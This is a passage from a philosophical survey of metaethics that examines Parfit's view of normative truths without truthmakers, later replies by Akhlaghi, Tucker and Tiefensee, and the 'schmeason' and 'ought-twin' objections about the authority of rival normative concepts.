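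The reconstruction also answers the complaint that nobody can tell Parfit's view from robust realism. Robust realists think pure normative truths have non-natural truthmakers, whereas Parfit thought they have none. We still need a reason to believe Parfit was right.

### Which other truths might lack truthmakers?

The obvious way to support him is to find other truths that lack truthmakers and show that truths about reasons resemble them. Akhlaghi considers several candidates for such truths.

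Parfit often mentioned logic. Perhaps nothing in the world makes it true that a certain form of argument is valid. But the most plausible explanation is that validity is just a matter of the relations between what the premises and the conclusion say. That would be a reduction of validity, and non-realist cognitivists deny that a similar reduction is possible for the property of being a reason.

Analytic truths may not need truthmakers either, because the meanings of the words seem to be enough. But non-realist cognitivists think the basic truths about reasons are synthetic, so they cannot use this explanation.

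Truths about what is missing, such as "There are no unicorns", seem to be true because of an absence, and it is odd to think of an absence as a thing that makes a sentence true. Truths about the past pose a similar problem for anyone who thinks that past things no longer exist. Yet both kinds of truth depend on how the world is or was. If someone found a unicorn, the claim about unicorns would be false, and if Caesar had stayed in Gaul, he would not have crossed the Rubicon. But nothing that anyone could find or could have done would make the agony principle false.

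Akhlaghi thinks that necessary truths are the best candidates for truths without truthmakers. The metaphysician Peter Simons described them as true "come (or exist) what may", which is also how Parfit described the basic truths about reasons. Unlike the agony principle, many necessary truths of mathematics are existence claims, such as "There is an even prime number". But if a necessary truth needs no truthmaker because it would hold whatever existed, this difference should not matter. The comparison does require pure normative truths to be necessary in the strongest sense, which Fine and Rosen have questioned.

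### The dilemma

Even if necessary truths lack truthmakers, Akhlaghi sees a further problem. The metaphysicians Ross Cameron and Julian Dodd have argued that it is unstable to believe in truthmakers for some truths and not for others. Many people believe in truthmakers because truth seems to them to depend on the world, and this appears to be a thought about truth in general, not about particular kinds of truth. If some truths don't need truthmakers, it is unclear why any would.

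A non-realist cognitivist then seems to have two choices: accept that every truth has a truthmaker, which contradicts the position, or give up truthmakers altogether. Giving them up removes the contrast between truths about roses and truths about reasons, which Akhlaghi uses to explain why only truths about roses describe what exists.

One way out is to return to the idea that truth differs between domains. Truths about roses might correspond to facts that are parts of reality, while truths about reasons are true in the deflationist's sense and state facts only in the sense that any true claim does. This would also avoid Suikkanen's dilemma about facts. Non-realist cognitivists could deny that there are normative facts of the first kind, unlike robust realists, and accept normative facts of the second kind, unlike error theorists.

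Akhlaghi has three doubts about this. First, a claim may be true in the deflationist's sense and still have a truthmaker. "The rose is red" is true if and only if the rose is red, and that doesn't stop the rose from making it true. Second, it is unclear why claims about reasons should qualify for the lighter kind of truth. An opponent might say that if these claims have no truthmakers, they are false. Third, if the only reason to believe in two kinds of truth and two kinds of fact is that this avoids objections to non-realist cognitivism, its defenders can again be suspected of cheating.

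### Normative trivialism

Akhlaghi proposed a better answer in his doctoral thesis (under the surname Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh), taking it from Cameron's later work on mathematics. Cameron calls a truth *trivial* if nothing about the world has to be a certain way for it to be true. Such a truth need not be obvious or uninteresting. It is trivial that two and two are four, but not that the Bodleian Library has more philosophy books than self-help books, since that depends on which books it holds.

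Cameron thinks that the trivial truths and the necessary truths are the same truths. He argues for this in both directions:

1. *Trivial truths are necessary.* Suppose that a truth required nothing of the world, but was false in some other possible world. Nothing about the two worlds would then explain why it was true in one and false in the other. We should avoid believing in differences that nothing explains.
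2. *Necessary truths are trivial.* Suppose that "there is an even prime number" were true only because the number two exists. Since the claim is necessary, the number two would have to exist necessarily, and we would need to explain why. We could appeal to another necessary truth, which would need explaining in turn, or we could stop at a necessity that nothing explains. If the claim requires nothing of the world, this problem does not arise.

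Akhlaghi applies this to pure normative truths and calls the result *normative trivialism*. It gives non-realist cognitivists a principled reason to believe in truthmakers for some truths and not for others. Contingent truths need truthmakers because they require the world to be a certain way. Necessary truths, including the agony principle, require nothing of the world and so need no truthmakers. He thinks this also explains why pure normative truths are necessary, since if they require nothing of the world, they would be true however the world was. Robust realists must assume more to explain the truth and necessity of these principles, because they seem to need normative relations that exist in every possible world.

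Trivialism probably cannot do all of this. The main reason to think that the agony principle requires nothing of the world is that it seems necessary, so we cannot also use the claim that it requires nothing as evidence that it is necessary. Akhlaghi would need an independent argument that pure normative truths are trivial.

Trivialism also makes the dispute about necessity more important. If Fine and Rosen are right that some moral principles are metaphysically contingent, then by Cameron's reasoning the truth of those principles depends on something about the world. A non-realist cognitivist who had accepted trivialism would have to look for what it depends on, and would probably become a robust realist or a naturalist.

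Trivialism also doesn't help us choose between rival principles. Subjectivists usually think it is a necessary truth that only facts about how our acts serve our desires give us reasons. Trivialists would say that this principle, like the agony principle, requires nothing of the world if it is true. So they can explain how the agony principle could be true in a world without normative relations, but not why it is true and the subjectivist's principle is false. Parfit would have said that we can settle that only by thinking about agony and desire.

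### Doing without normative properties

Parfit insisted that there are normative properties, though only in a sense that carries no commitment. In *Avoiding Moral Commitment*, Tucker (2024) argues that relaxed realists would do better to drop these properties and keep only the normative truths.

The proposal does surprisingly well on Quine's test. For "elephants are grey" to be true, there must be elephants, but on Quine's view there need not also be a thing called greyness. Similarly, "Sally's act is right" commits us to Sally's act but not to rightness. Sentences that seem to be about moral properties are more awkward, but we can often rephrase them. People who don't believe in holes can say that a piece of cheese has a certain shape instead of saying that it has three holes. In the same way, we can replace "there is a reason for Sally to help Lucy" with a sentence of the form "this fact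 is a reason for Sally to help Lucy", in which "is a reason for" describes the fact and doesn't name a thing.

Daniel Nolan offered a harder example, "Tim's virtue deserves reward". We might rephrase this as "Tim deserves a reward because he is virtuous", but Nolan objected that Tim may also have done something that counts against rewarding him. Tucker replies that a rephrasing only has to serve the speaker's purpose on that occasion. A speaker who has Tim's misdeeds in mind can say that Tim would deserve a reward if not for them.

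Rephrasing sentences just to avoid believing in something would again look like cheating, so Tucker gives a general reason to reject these properties: we should believe only in properties that help explain something, and relaxed realists already concede that moral properties do not. Harman had made a similar demand of moral *truths*, but Tucker applies it only to claims about what exists, so a relaxed realist can accept it and still believe truths that explain nothing we observe.

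Amie Thomasson calls her approach easy ontology. She thinks that anyone who knows how we use the word "property" can infer "this act has the property of being right" from "this act is right", and that nothing more is needed for there to be such a property. Parfit said much the same about his lightweight properties. If they are right, Parfit and Tucker agree about what the world is like and disagree mainly about whether to talk of properties.

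Tucker also treats truthmakers differently from Akhlaghi, who had proposed that nothing makes fundamental moral truths true. Tucker says that a good person can make it true that this person is good, although the same person might have been bad, just as a red rose can make it true that it is red although it might have been yellow. Fundamental moral truths do not depend on any particular person or act, so he proposes that *everything* makes them true. Assuming that utilitarianism is a necessary truth, he writes that "the existence of this sentence may guarantee that utilitarianism is true."

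They reach these opposite conclusions because they use "make true" differently. Akhlaghi means that a truthmaker explains a truth, and a sentence on a page does not explain why agony gives people reasons. Tucker means only that if the truthmaker exists, the claim cannot be false. Any existing thing meets that condition for a necessary truth. Tucker can therefore say that every truth has a truthmaker and escape Akhlaghi's dilemma, but only because his truthmakers need not explain the truths they make true. If my teacup makes both arithmetic and ethics true in his sense, we still don't know why either is true.

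Tucker acknowledges that his argument shifts attention from what relaxed realists think exists to what they think needs explaining, and he says critics should focus on the latter. He prefers the view that only some truths need explaining, and that fundamental moral truths do not because they are unworldly in roughly the sense that Howard and Laskowski took from Fine.

Dropping normative properties creates another problem for someone with Parfit's aims. Parfit wanted to say that being what we ought to do is a *different* property from any natural one. A naturalist can now ask why "what we ought to do" should not stand for the property of minimising suffering, rather than for no property, since that property exists anyway and would add nothing to the list of what exists. Tucker can still argue that truths about what we ought to do are not natural truths, but he needs an argument that does not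 depend on their being about a normative property.

### What do normative words mean?

David Copp raised a related problem in 2018. Most realists think words get their meanings largely from what they represent. On this view, "good" means what it does because it stands for the property of goodness. If there is no such property, or if it exists only as a result of the way we talk, goodness cannot explain what "good" means.

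In *Metasemantics for the Relaxed*, Tiefensee accepts that relaxed realists need to explain why moral words mean what they do. She argues that even if they are right that nothing metaphysically interesting can be said about moral objectivity, it is not believable that nothing explains why "right" means *right* and not *blue* or *table*. They also cannot explain a moral word's meaning by saying when sentences that contain it are true. If "'snooping is wrong' is true" just means that snooping is wrong, we have to understand "wrong" before we can understand the explanation.

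She recommends inferentialism, which the American philosopher Robert Brandom developed. Inferentialists explain what a word means by how people may use it in giving and asking for reasons. Tiefensee illustrates the main kinds of step with a bicycle:

- Someone sees a red bicycle across the road and says that it is red. This is a step from the world into language.
- They infer that the bicycle is coloured. This is a step within language.
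- They judge that the bicycle urgently needs a check, and take it to the repair shop. This is a step from language into action.

Some words let us talk about these steps. Before people had the words "if" and "then", they could go from "it is red" to "it is coloured", but they could not say that if something is red, it is coloured. "If" is useful and has a definite meaning, although it represents no object or property in the world. Tiefensee thinks that moral words similarly let us talk about the steps from belief to action. Scientists use theoretical words to organise the steps from observation to belief, and on her account we use words like "good" in moral theories to sort out which steps from belief to action are good.

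Applied to reasons, this suggests that a person who calls future agony a reason to avoid it is endorsing the step from "this would be agony" to avoiding it. The step must be one people are *entitled* to take, not just one they usually take. So Tiefensee explains the meaning of normative words using other normative notions, such as entitlement and commitment. Tiefensee counts this as an advantage, since someone who thinks normative concepts are irreducible should expect any good explanation of them to use normative terms somewhere. A naturalist might complain that it only moves the problem.

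Her account also explains the dispute about agony on future Tuesdays. Parfit and a subjectivist understand each other because they use "reason" to do the same job. They can still disagree about whether the man is entitled to ignore the agony, because the word's job does not settle which steps are good. An account of meaning can't fairly be expected to settle that too. Because hers doesn't, it answers Copp's question about meaning but leaves Suikkanen's question about truth unanswered.

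### Expressivism under another name?

Tiefensee admits to another worry. She believes that there are irreducible moral truths, that they do not depend on our minds, that we know some of them, and that none of this involves any weighty metaphysics. Sophisticated expressivists such as Blackburn and Gibbard now accept all of these claims. If she means something weightier than they do by "truth" or "belief", she seems to become a robust realist. If she means the same as they do, she seems to be an expressivist. Akhlaghi mentions Annika Böddeling as one of those who suspect that Parfit's view is really a version of quasi-realism. Parfit thought instead that the best version of quasi-realism was a version of his own view.

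Tiefensee's answer follows James Dreier's suggestion that theories which agree about which moral claims are true can still be distinguished by how they explain what it is to make such a claim. Expressivists start with attitudes or plans, while inferentialists start with the role of moral words in reasoning. Tucker makes the same distinction. He says that however expressivists refine their view, they have to keep some connection between moral judgements and states like desire, while relaxed realists do not need one.

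This is a real difference, and it fits Parfit's distinction between reasons and motives. If a smoker judges that she has a strong reason to stop but feels no inclination to, a non-realist cognitivist can say that she has a belief that does not move her, whereas an expressivist has to find some attitude or plan for her judgement to express.

But the difference concerns the minds and words of people who make normative claims. It does not give those claims the stronger kind of truth that Parfit found missing from Gibbard's account. Tiefensee concedes that relaxed realism is not an entirely new theory of moral language, since it borrows an account other philosophers had developed. In *Relaxing about Moral Truths*, where she considers only whether there are moral truths, she even counts Blackburn and Gibbard as relaxed realists.

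The rest of the dispute seems to be partly, but not wholly, about words. Parfit could have stopped using the word "property", or Tucker could start, and neither would have to change his mind about what anyone has reason to do. We can see what is not verbal by adapting Horgan and Timmons's story about another planet. Suppose that philosophers there call a claim about a person's reasons "objectively true" only if it follows from that person's own attitudes. They would say that it is not objectively true that the man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays has a reason to avoid it. Once we had translated their phrase, we could agree with them, since they would mean only that no such reason follows from his attitudes. But Parfit and the subjectivists disagree about whether he has a reason all the same, and no translation could settle that.

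## Why follow these reasons and not others? Rival normative concepts, 2011–2026

If philosophers on another planet merely use "objectively true" differently from us, translation can show that we never disagreed. Translation is less comforting if the people there use a concept of their own to decide how to live. As Andrew Sepielli recounts in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, Enoch imagined such a community in 2011. Its members think about "counter-reasons" much as we think about reasons. When they judge that there is a counter-reason to do something, they tend to do it, and they criticise people who don't. But they find it rather obvious that if an act will cause them pain, that is a counter-reason *for* doing it. In *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, Tristram McPherson (2010) raised the same objection with what he called "schmeasons". People have a schmeason to do something just to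 the extent that it will increase net suffering.

Suppose that a schmeasoner holds his hand in a flame because it hurts. We tell him that he has a decisive reason to take it out. Without having any false beliefs, he can agree and reply that he has a decisive schmeason to leave it there. Unlike the reliability challenge, this objection applies even if both communities have true beliefs. The difficulty is to explain why truths about reasons should have more authority over what people do than truths about schmeasons.

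McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, contrast this kind of authority with the "generic" normativity of board games and social clubs. Roughly, authoritative norms would settle what people "really and truly" should do. A player who knows that a move breaks the rules of chess can still wonder whether to make it, perhaps to amuse a child. Parfit's claims about reasons were supposed to leave no such question open. The objection is that if truths about reasons don't require anything to exist, it takes so little for them to be true that they may have no more authority than the rules of a game.

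### What Scanlon's domains allow

Talk of schmeasons seems to meet Scanlon's condition that claims in one domain must not conflict with claims in another. Schmeasoners can accept all of physics and psychology and agree with us about which acts cause pain. They need not contradict us about reasons either, since calling something a schmeason is not calling it a reason. By our standards, it is bad that they ignore reasons, and by theirs it is "schbad" that we ignore schmeasons. Scanlon has no standards outside every domain with which to rank the two.

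Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, argue that Scanlon's condition is too permissive. They imagine an orderly way of talking about magical elves who live in a part of the universe causally cut off from ours. This talk conflicts with nothing we know, but that is hardly a reason to believe in the elves. Scanlon wrote of such cases that the only question is "whether we have any reason to be concerned with these entities". He could likewise say that we have no reason to be concerned with schmeasons, but a schmeasoner can answer that he has no schmeason to be concerned with reasons.

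A quietist might instead distinguish domains by the purpose of each way of talking. Warren and Thomasson recommend this because they think relaxed realists who appeal to domains still have to explain how to tell them apart and why each deserves its own standards. This approach would separate talk about reasons, which guides action, from talk about elves. But schmeasoners use "schmeason" to guide action too, so its function gives us no reason to prefer our word to theirs.

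Scanlon thought the problem was an illusion, because conclusions about counter-reasons conflict with ours "only insofar as they are interpreted as conclusions about reasons". If Enoch's imaginary people mean that pain counts in favour of an act, they are talking about reasons and are mistaken; if they mean something else, they have not contradicted us. Someone who wonders whether to follow reasons or schmeasons is wondering what to do, which for Scanlon is already a question about reasons, and the fact that burning ourselves would hurt is obviously no reason to do it.

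Enoch and McPherson answer that something is wrong with the schmeasoners even if all their beliefs are true, so their question was not whether the two communities disagree. They compare the case to Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". On one version, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. People who sorted things into grue and not grue could have only true things to say, but they would be grouping green emeralds with blue ones that nobody had yet dug up. Enoch and McPherson think that schmeasoners similarly miss the normative structure of reality. Scanlon cannot say this, and they compare him to a reader of one novel who judges a second novel by what is true in the first, when a reader of the second can judge the first in the same way.

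The comparison with novels is not entirely fair, because Scanlon thinks claims about reasons are simply true, not true in a story. But two sets of simply true claims can also be symmetrical, so the objection does not depend on the comparison.

The threat to Parfit's view depends on what sort of concept "schmeason" is. If the word just means "fact that an act would increase suffering", truths about schmeasons are natural truths in unfamiliar language, and nobody denies that there are such truths. The man with his hand in the flame then has no rival normative knowledge. He knows that the flame hurts and acts on that fact in a way he has no reason to. To threaten Parfit's view, the schmeasoners need a concept as hard to define as our concept of a reason, with its own synthetic truths that hold whatever exists. Parfit thought that nothing in reality makes truths about reasons true, so it is unclear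 on what grounds he could deny that there are such truths about schmeasons.

### Two concepts with one role

Matti Eklund gave the objection a general form in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He restates it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), where he considers whether expressivists can answer it. He uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of normative words from that of other words, such as their part in guiding action. Two concepts are "conflicting alternatives" if they have the same normative role but pick out different properties.

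One of Clarke-Doane's examples, with some details added, shows what this would involve. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Suppose that we ought to divert it, and that another community has a concept, *ought-twin*, which its members use as we use "ought". They reach conclusions about what they ought-twin to do, usually act on them, and blame people who don't. But the concept picks out a different property, which diverting the tram lacks. So it is true both that we ought to divert the tram and that we ought-twin not to.

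We can add that we ought to do what we ought to do, but we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. If we say that our concept is the better one to use, the other community can say that theirs is better-twin. Any normative word we use to compare the concepts has its own twin. McPherson has called this symmetry alarming.

Rival normative concepts need not trouble every realist. Eklund distinguishes "mere" realists, who think only that some normative claims are objectively true, from "ardent" realists, who also think that some acts are "favored from the point of view of reality". A mere realist can accept objective truths about both *ought* and *ought-twin* and deny that there is a further question about which to follow. Eklund suspects this may be his own view. Mere realism would not have satisfied Parfit. He could not have said that part of reality favours avoiding agony, but he thought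 that the man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays goes wrong in a way that matters. Even if the man had a true belief about what he ought-twin to do, Parfit would hardly have called his choice just as good.

The simplest response is to deny that conflicting alternatives are possible. Perhaps any concept with the role of "ought" automatically picks out the same property. The other community would then be talking about what we ought to do, and would be wrong about the tram. Eklund objects that it is mysterious how a role in motivating people could determine which acts a word applies to, and that prominent theories of what normative words refer to also appeal to other factors, such as what causes people to use them. He adds that even if the role did fix the reference, a community could have a whole system of normative concepts different from ours, none with quite the role of "ought", and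 we could still wonder which system to live by.

*Against Schmought* (2021) offers another way to exclude the rivals, based on what it takes to apply a concept like "ought". It argues that applying such a concept involves commitments in a person's attitudes, and that someone with these commitments cannot rationally tolerate the possibility of such rivals. That seems plausible for a person who sincerely concludes that they ought to divert the tram. But members of the other community would presumably have matching commitments, so the argument would explain why each side rejects the other's concept without showing which side is right to do so.

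### Does knowing what we ought to do settle what to do?

Clarke-Doane concludes that no fact about what we ought to do can settle what to do. He calls his argument the new open question argument, because he thinks it extends Moore's from natural facts to normative ones: we can know what we ought to do and still wonder whether to do it. He first set this out in *Morality and Mathematics*. In his 2026 comments on Williamson, Clarke-Doane uses it against every cognitivist. Applied to the tram, the argument goes roughly like this:

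1. We know that we ought to divert the tram.
2. We also know that we ought-twin not to divert it.
3. Someone who knows both of these things can still wonder whether to do what they ought to do or what they ought-twin to do.
4. If knowing what we ought to do settled what to do, nobody with this knowledge could still wonder.
5. So knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

Clarke-Doane grants his opponents that we really ought, all things considered, to divert the tram, that we have most reason to, and that it would be rational. He also accepts Williamson's realism about such truths. Unlike Horgan and Timmons, he is not arguing about what words refer to. Even if both communities' words referred to the same property, an all-knowing expert on language could not tell us what to do about the tram by telling us what our words mean.

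Clarke-Doane is asking about someone who, like the person by the tram, has not yet reached a conclusion about what to do. It is therefore no answer to say, as Parfit believed, that a person may know what they ought to do and lack any motivation to do it. That view concerns people who fail to act on conclusions they have already reached.

A second reply is that *ought* picks out a more natural property than *ought-twin*. A natural property, in this sense, marks a real division in the world, as being green does and being grue does not. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out a more natural property because the foods it covers all contain a certain chemical element. We would not infer that this community has better taste. So if "natural" is not a normative word, whether a property is natural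 seems irrelevant to what to do. If it is normative, it has a twin, and we can ask whether to follow the natural property or the natural-twin one.

Third, there may be no property of being what we ought-twin to do, since not every predicate need correspond to a property. Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to believe that properties are scarce but include normative ones. He also thinks the question would remain even if there were no rivals, because we could still wonder whether to consult normative properties at all when deciding how to act.

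The argument depends heavily on that last claim, which Clarke-Doane supports with the case of a drowning child. To settle whether to help, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can reach him, but not that helping would be good. Bernard Williams complained that people who check for such further facts have "one thought too many". This is persuasive about goodness, but less so about reasons in Parfit's sense. For Parfit, the reason is the fact that the child is drowning, and a person can respond to it without thinking about any normative property. But responding to that fact as a *reason* to jump in seems to involve taking it to count in favour of jumping in. Someone who knew that the child was drowning, but didn't take this to count in favour of anything, would not have settled what to do.

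In a 2025 symposium on Clarke-Doane's book, Sarah McGrath objected that some facts clearly settle what attitude to have, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, written in 2024 for the same symposium, Clarke-Doane answers that what will happen does not even imply what we *ought* to expect, so it is hard to see why it would settle what to expect. He adds that a person can accept the premises of an argument and still wonder whether to draw the conclusion. In some systems of logic, for instance, we cannot always infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". In his view, no facts settle such questions, because "settling what to do is an act, an expression of agency".

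McGrath's example is better than he allows. Knowing that it will rain includes expecting rain, so people who know it will rain cannot still wonder whether to expect it. For the same reason, the example does not help a non-realist cognitivist very much. For the parallel to hold, knowing that we ought to divert the tram would have to include intending to divert it. Parfit could not say that, because he distinguished reasons from motives.

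McGrath's other objection was that normative properties may have no rivals, as some philosophers think that consciousness has none. On their view, no property is just like consciousness except that slightly different creatures have it. Clarke-Doane replies, as he does to people who think that properties are scarce, that we could still ask whether to consult the normative ones. McGrath had also suggested that people who deliberate may go straight from the underlying reasons to a decision, while normative theories *explain* why the things to do are the things to do. She compared these theories to grammars, which linguists do not write to tell people how to talk. Clarke-Doane fears that this would make ethics no more practical than psychology. But such an explanation could do more than this comparison suggests. If we learn that we diverted the tram only because we disliked the person on the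 other track, we may well decide differently next time. We can use a theory of which considerations count to correct ourselves in the same way, even if we rarely think about it when we act.

The most direct reply is that wondering whether to divert the tram just *is* wondering whether we ought to, so knowing that we ought to settles the question. This is close to Scanlon's answer about schmeasons. Clarke-Doane presents defenders of this reply with a dilemma about the word "settles". If it stands for a factual relation, there is also a settling-twin relation, and we can wonder whether to settle or settle-twin the question. If it expresses a commitment instead, the regress stops, but only because something other than a belief has closed the question, which would vindicate non-cognitivists.

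The factual half of this dilemma is weak. Counting the eggs in a box settles how many there are, and defining another relation, settling-twin, between the box and a different number can't reopen the question. So the argument depends on the third step, that someone who knows what they ought to do can intelligibly wonder whether to do it. Moore's argument depended on a similar impression, and the paradox of analysis showed that a question can seem open when it isn't. Perhaps a visitor who hesitates between the two concepts knows only what each community calls "ought", and has not yet decided what they ought to do. Clarke-Doane stipulates that the visitor does know this, but a defender of the no-gap reply can say that such a visitor could not exist.

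Even if that reply succeeds, the symmetry remains. For members of the other community, knowing what they ought-twin to do would settle the question just as firmly.

Clarke-Doane thinks that only non-cognitivists avoid his argument, and only if they explain "what ought I to do?" in terms of the question of what to do. On such a view, we settle the question by forming an intention. Two rival normative truths can hold together, but we cannot carry out both an intention to divert the tram and an intention to leave it alone. Eklund agrees that the further question might be practical rather than factual, but he denies that expressivists can use this to show that some acts are objectively favoured. Hare, for example, tried to derive a form of consequentialism from three features of moral judgements: they prescribe acts, apply to all similar cases and override other considerations. Even if his derivation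 were sound, we could ask why anyone should make judgements with these features instead of slightly different ones. Expressivists can explain how people settle the question of what to do, but schmeasoners settle it too, so the explanation does not show that some acts are objectively favoured.

### Sepielli's answer from inside ethics

Sepielli, a quietist, thinks Enoch's and McPherson's objection deserves a better reply than Scanlon gave. He writes in *Précis of Pragmatist Quietism*, a summary of his 2022 book, that objective ethical truths "neither require nor admit of vindication" from considerations without ethical significance. He therefore cannot rank reasons above schmeasons by appealing to metaphysics or to a theory of reference.

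His reply depends on how "thin" the two concepts are. He calls a concept completely thin if people can use it without having to draw any particular inferences between it and non-evaluative concepts. "Ought" seems to be completely thin, because someone who thinks that we ought to maximise pain is badly wrong but still has the concept. "Wittiest insult" is thicker, since a person who calls a remark the wittiest because it was so kind has not understood the word.

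Sepielli argues that if "reason" and "schmeason" are both completely thin and play the same role in people's motivation, they must apply to the same things. On his view, we find out what we have schmeason to do in the same way that we find out what we have reason to do, by thinking about pain, fairness and so on. If schmeasoners think they have a schmeason to burn themselves, they are wrong. He complains that Enoch and McPherson gave almost no grounds for thinking otherwise, except that these imaginary people talk that way.

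Suppose instead that "schmeason" is thicker, because nobody counts as using it unless they apply it to acts that increase suffering. Then the two standards can conflict, but Sepielli thinks that the standard of reasons has more authority. We can ask whether we ought to make the best basketball play and decide against it if the answer is no, but learning that what we ought to do is not the best basketball play doesn't make us reconsider in the same way. He says this is because "best basketball play" excludes most considerations in advance, whereas "ought" leaves all of them open. Someone might object that schmeasons are more "schmauthoritative", but Sepielli replies that this is either another completely thin concept that applies to the same things as "authoritative", or a thicker one with less authority.

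That leaves the possibility that "reason" and "schmeason" are equally thin but not completely thin. Sepielli admits that in that case he could not show that ethics is objective. But he finds this possibility implausible, because he thinks we could always introduce a completely thin concept by stipulation.

Sepielli's argument about thick concepts supports Parfit, who refused to define reasons in other terms. If the only way to guarantee that schmeasons favour pain is to build this into the word, schmeasons are less of a threat than they seemed. His argument about thin concepts treats the schmeasoners as people who disagree with us about a common subject and are mistaken. But they could use the same argument to conclude that *we* misapply "reason". The problem of authority then becomes the older problem of how we know that our own starting points are right. Someone satisfied with Chappell's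 answer to that problem can accept Sepielli's, but someone who found the match between our beliefs and the truth puzzling will still be puzzled.

### Does robust realism do any better?

Enoch and McPherson raised their objection to recommend robust realism. According to Sepielli, Enoch mainly denies that there are any counter-reasons, while McPherson allows that there is a schmeasons standard but denies that it picks out a robustly normative property. Both can say that the schmeasoners overlook part of reality, which a non-realist cognitivist cannot say.

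Clarke-Doane doubts that Enoch is entitled to deny that there are counter-reasons. Many philosophers who believe in non-natural properties think that properties are abundant, so that nearly any condition we can describe corresponds to one. If Enoch shares this view, as Clarke-Doane thinks he does, he must accept that every normative property has a twin. Sepielli points out that the denial would not be enough anyway, because nobody can deny that there are good football plays. Enoch would still have to explain why reasons have more authority than the standards of football.

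McPherson's proposal faces a dilemma that Eklund poses for anyone who calls some normative concepts "privileged". If "privileged" is a normative word, the other community's concepts can be privileged-twin. If it is a descriptive word, it doesn't seem to address the question of which concept to live by. In "Realism and the Absence of Value" (2018), Shamik Dasgupta raised the descriptive half of this dilemma against metaphysicians in general, arguing that people who believe in an objective distinction between natural and unnatural properties cannot explain why it is better to think in terms of the natural ones. His argument threatens even the comparison with "grue", which Enoch and McPherson treated as a clear case of a concept worse than ours.

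In 2017, Dasgupta raised what he called the problem of authority for non-naturalists, which is to explain why an irreducible property should have any bearing on how we should live merely by being part of the world. On this formulation, the symmetry between the two communities only reflects a deeper problem, which the robust realist would still have to answer even if there were no schmeasoners and no rival property. McPherson himself, in *Deliberative Authority and Representational Determinacy*, treats the special importance of normative thought in deliberation as a challenge for normative realists generally, not just for quietists.

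A remark of Sepielli's suggests a test of McPherson's proposal. Suppose metaphysicians discovered that "schmeason" picks out the more robust property and that "reason" is the gerrymandered concept, like "grue". If reasons got their authority from the structure of reality, we should then start causing as much suffering as we can. Almost nobody would draw that conclusion, and a robust realist who rejected it would be relying on a judgement about suffering, as Parfit did. Robust realists may reply that the discovery is impossible, because the robust property is necessarily the one that disfavours suffering. But to be sure of that, they must already be confident that suffering counts against an act.
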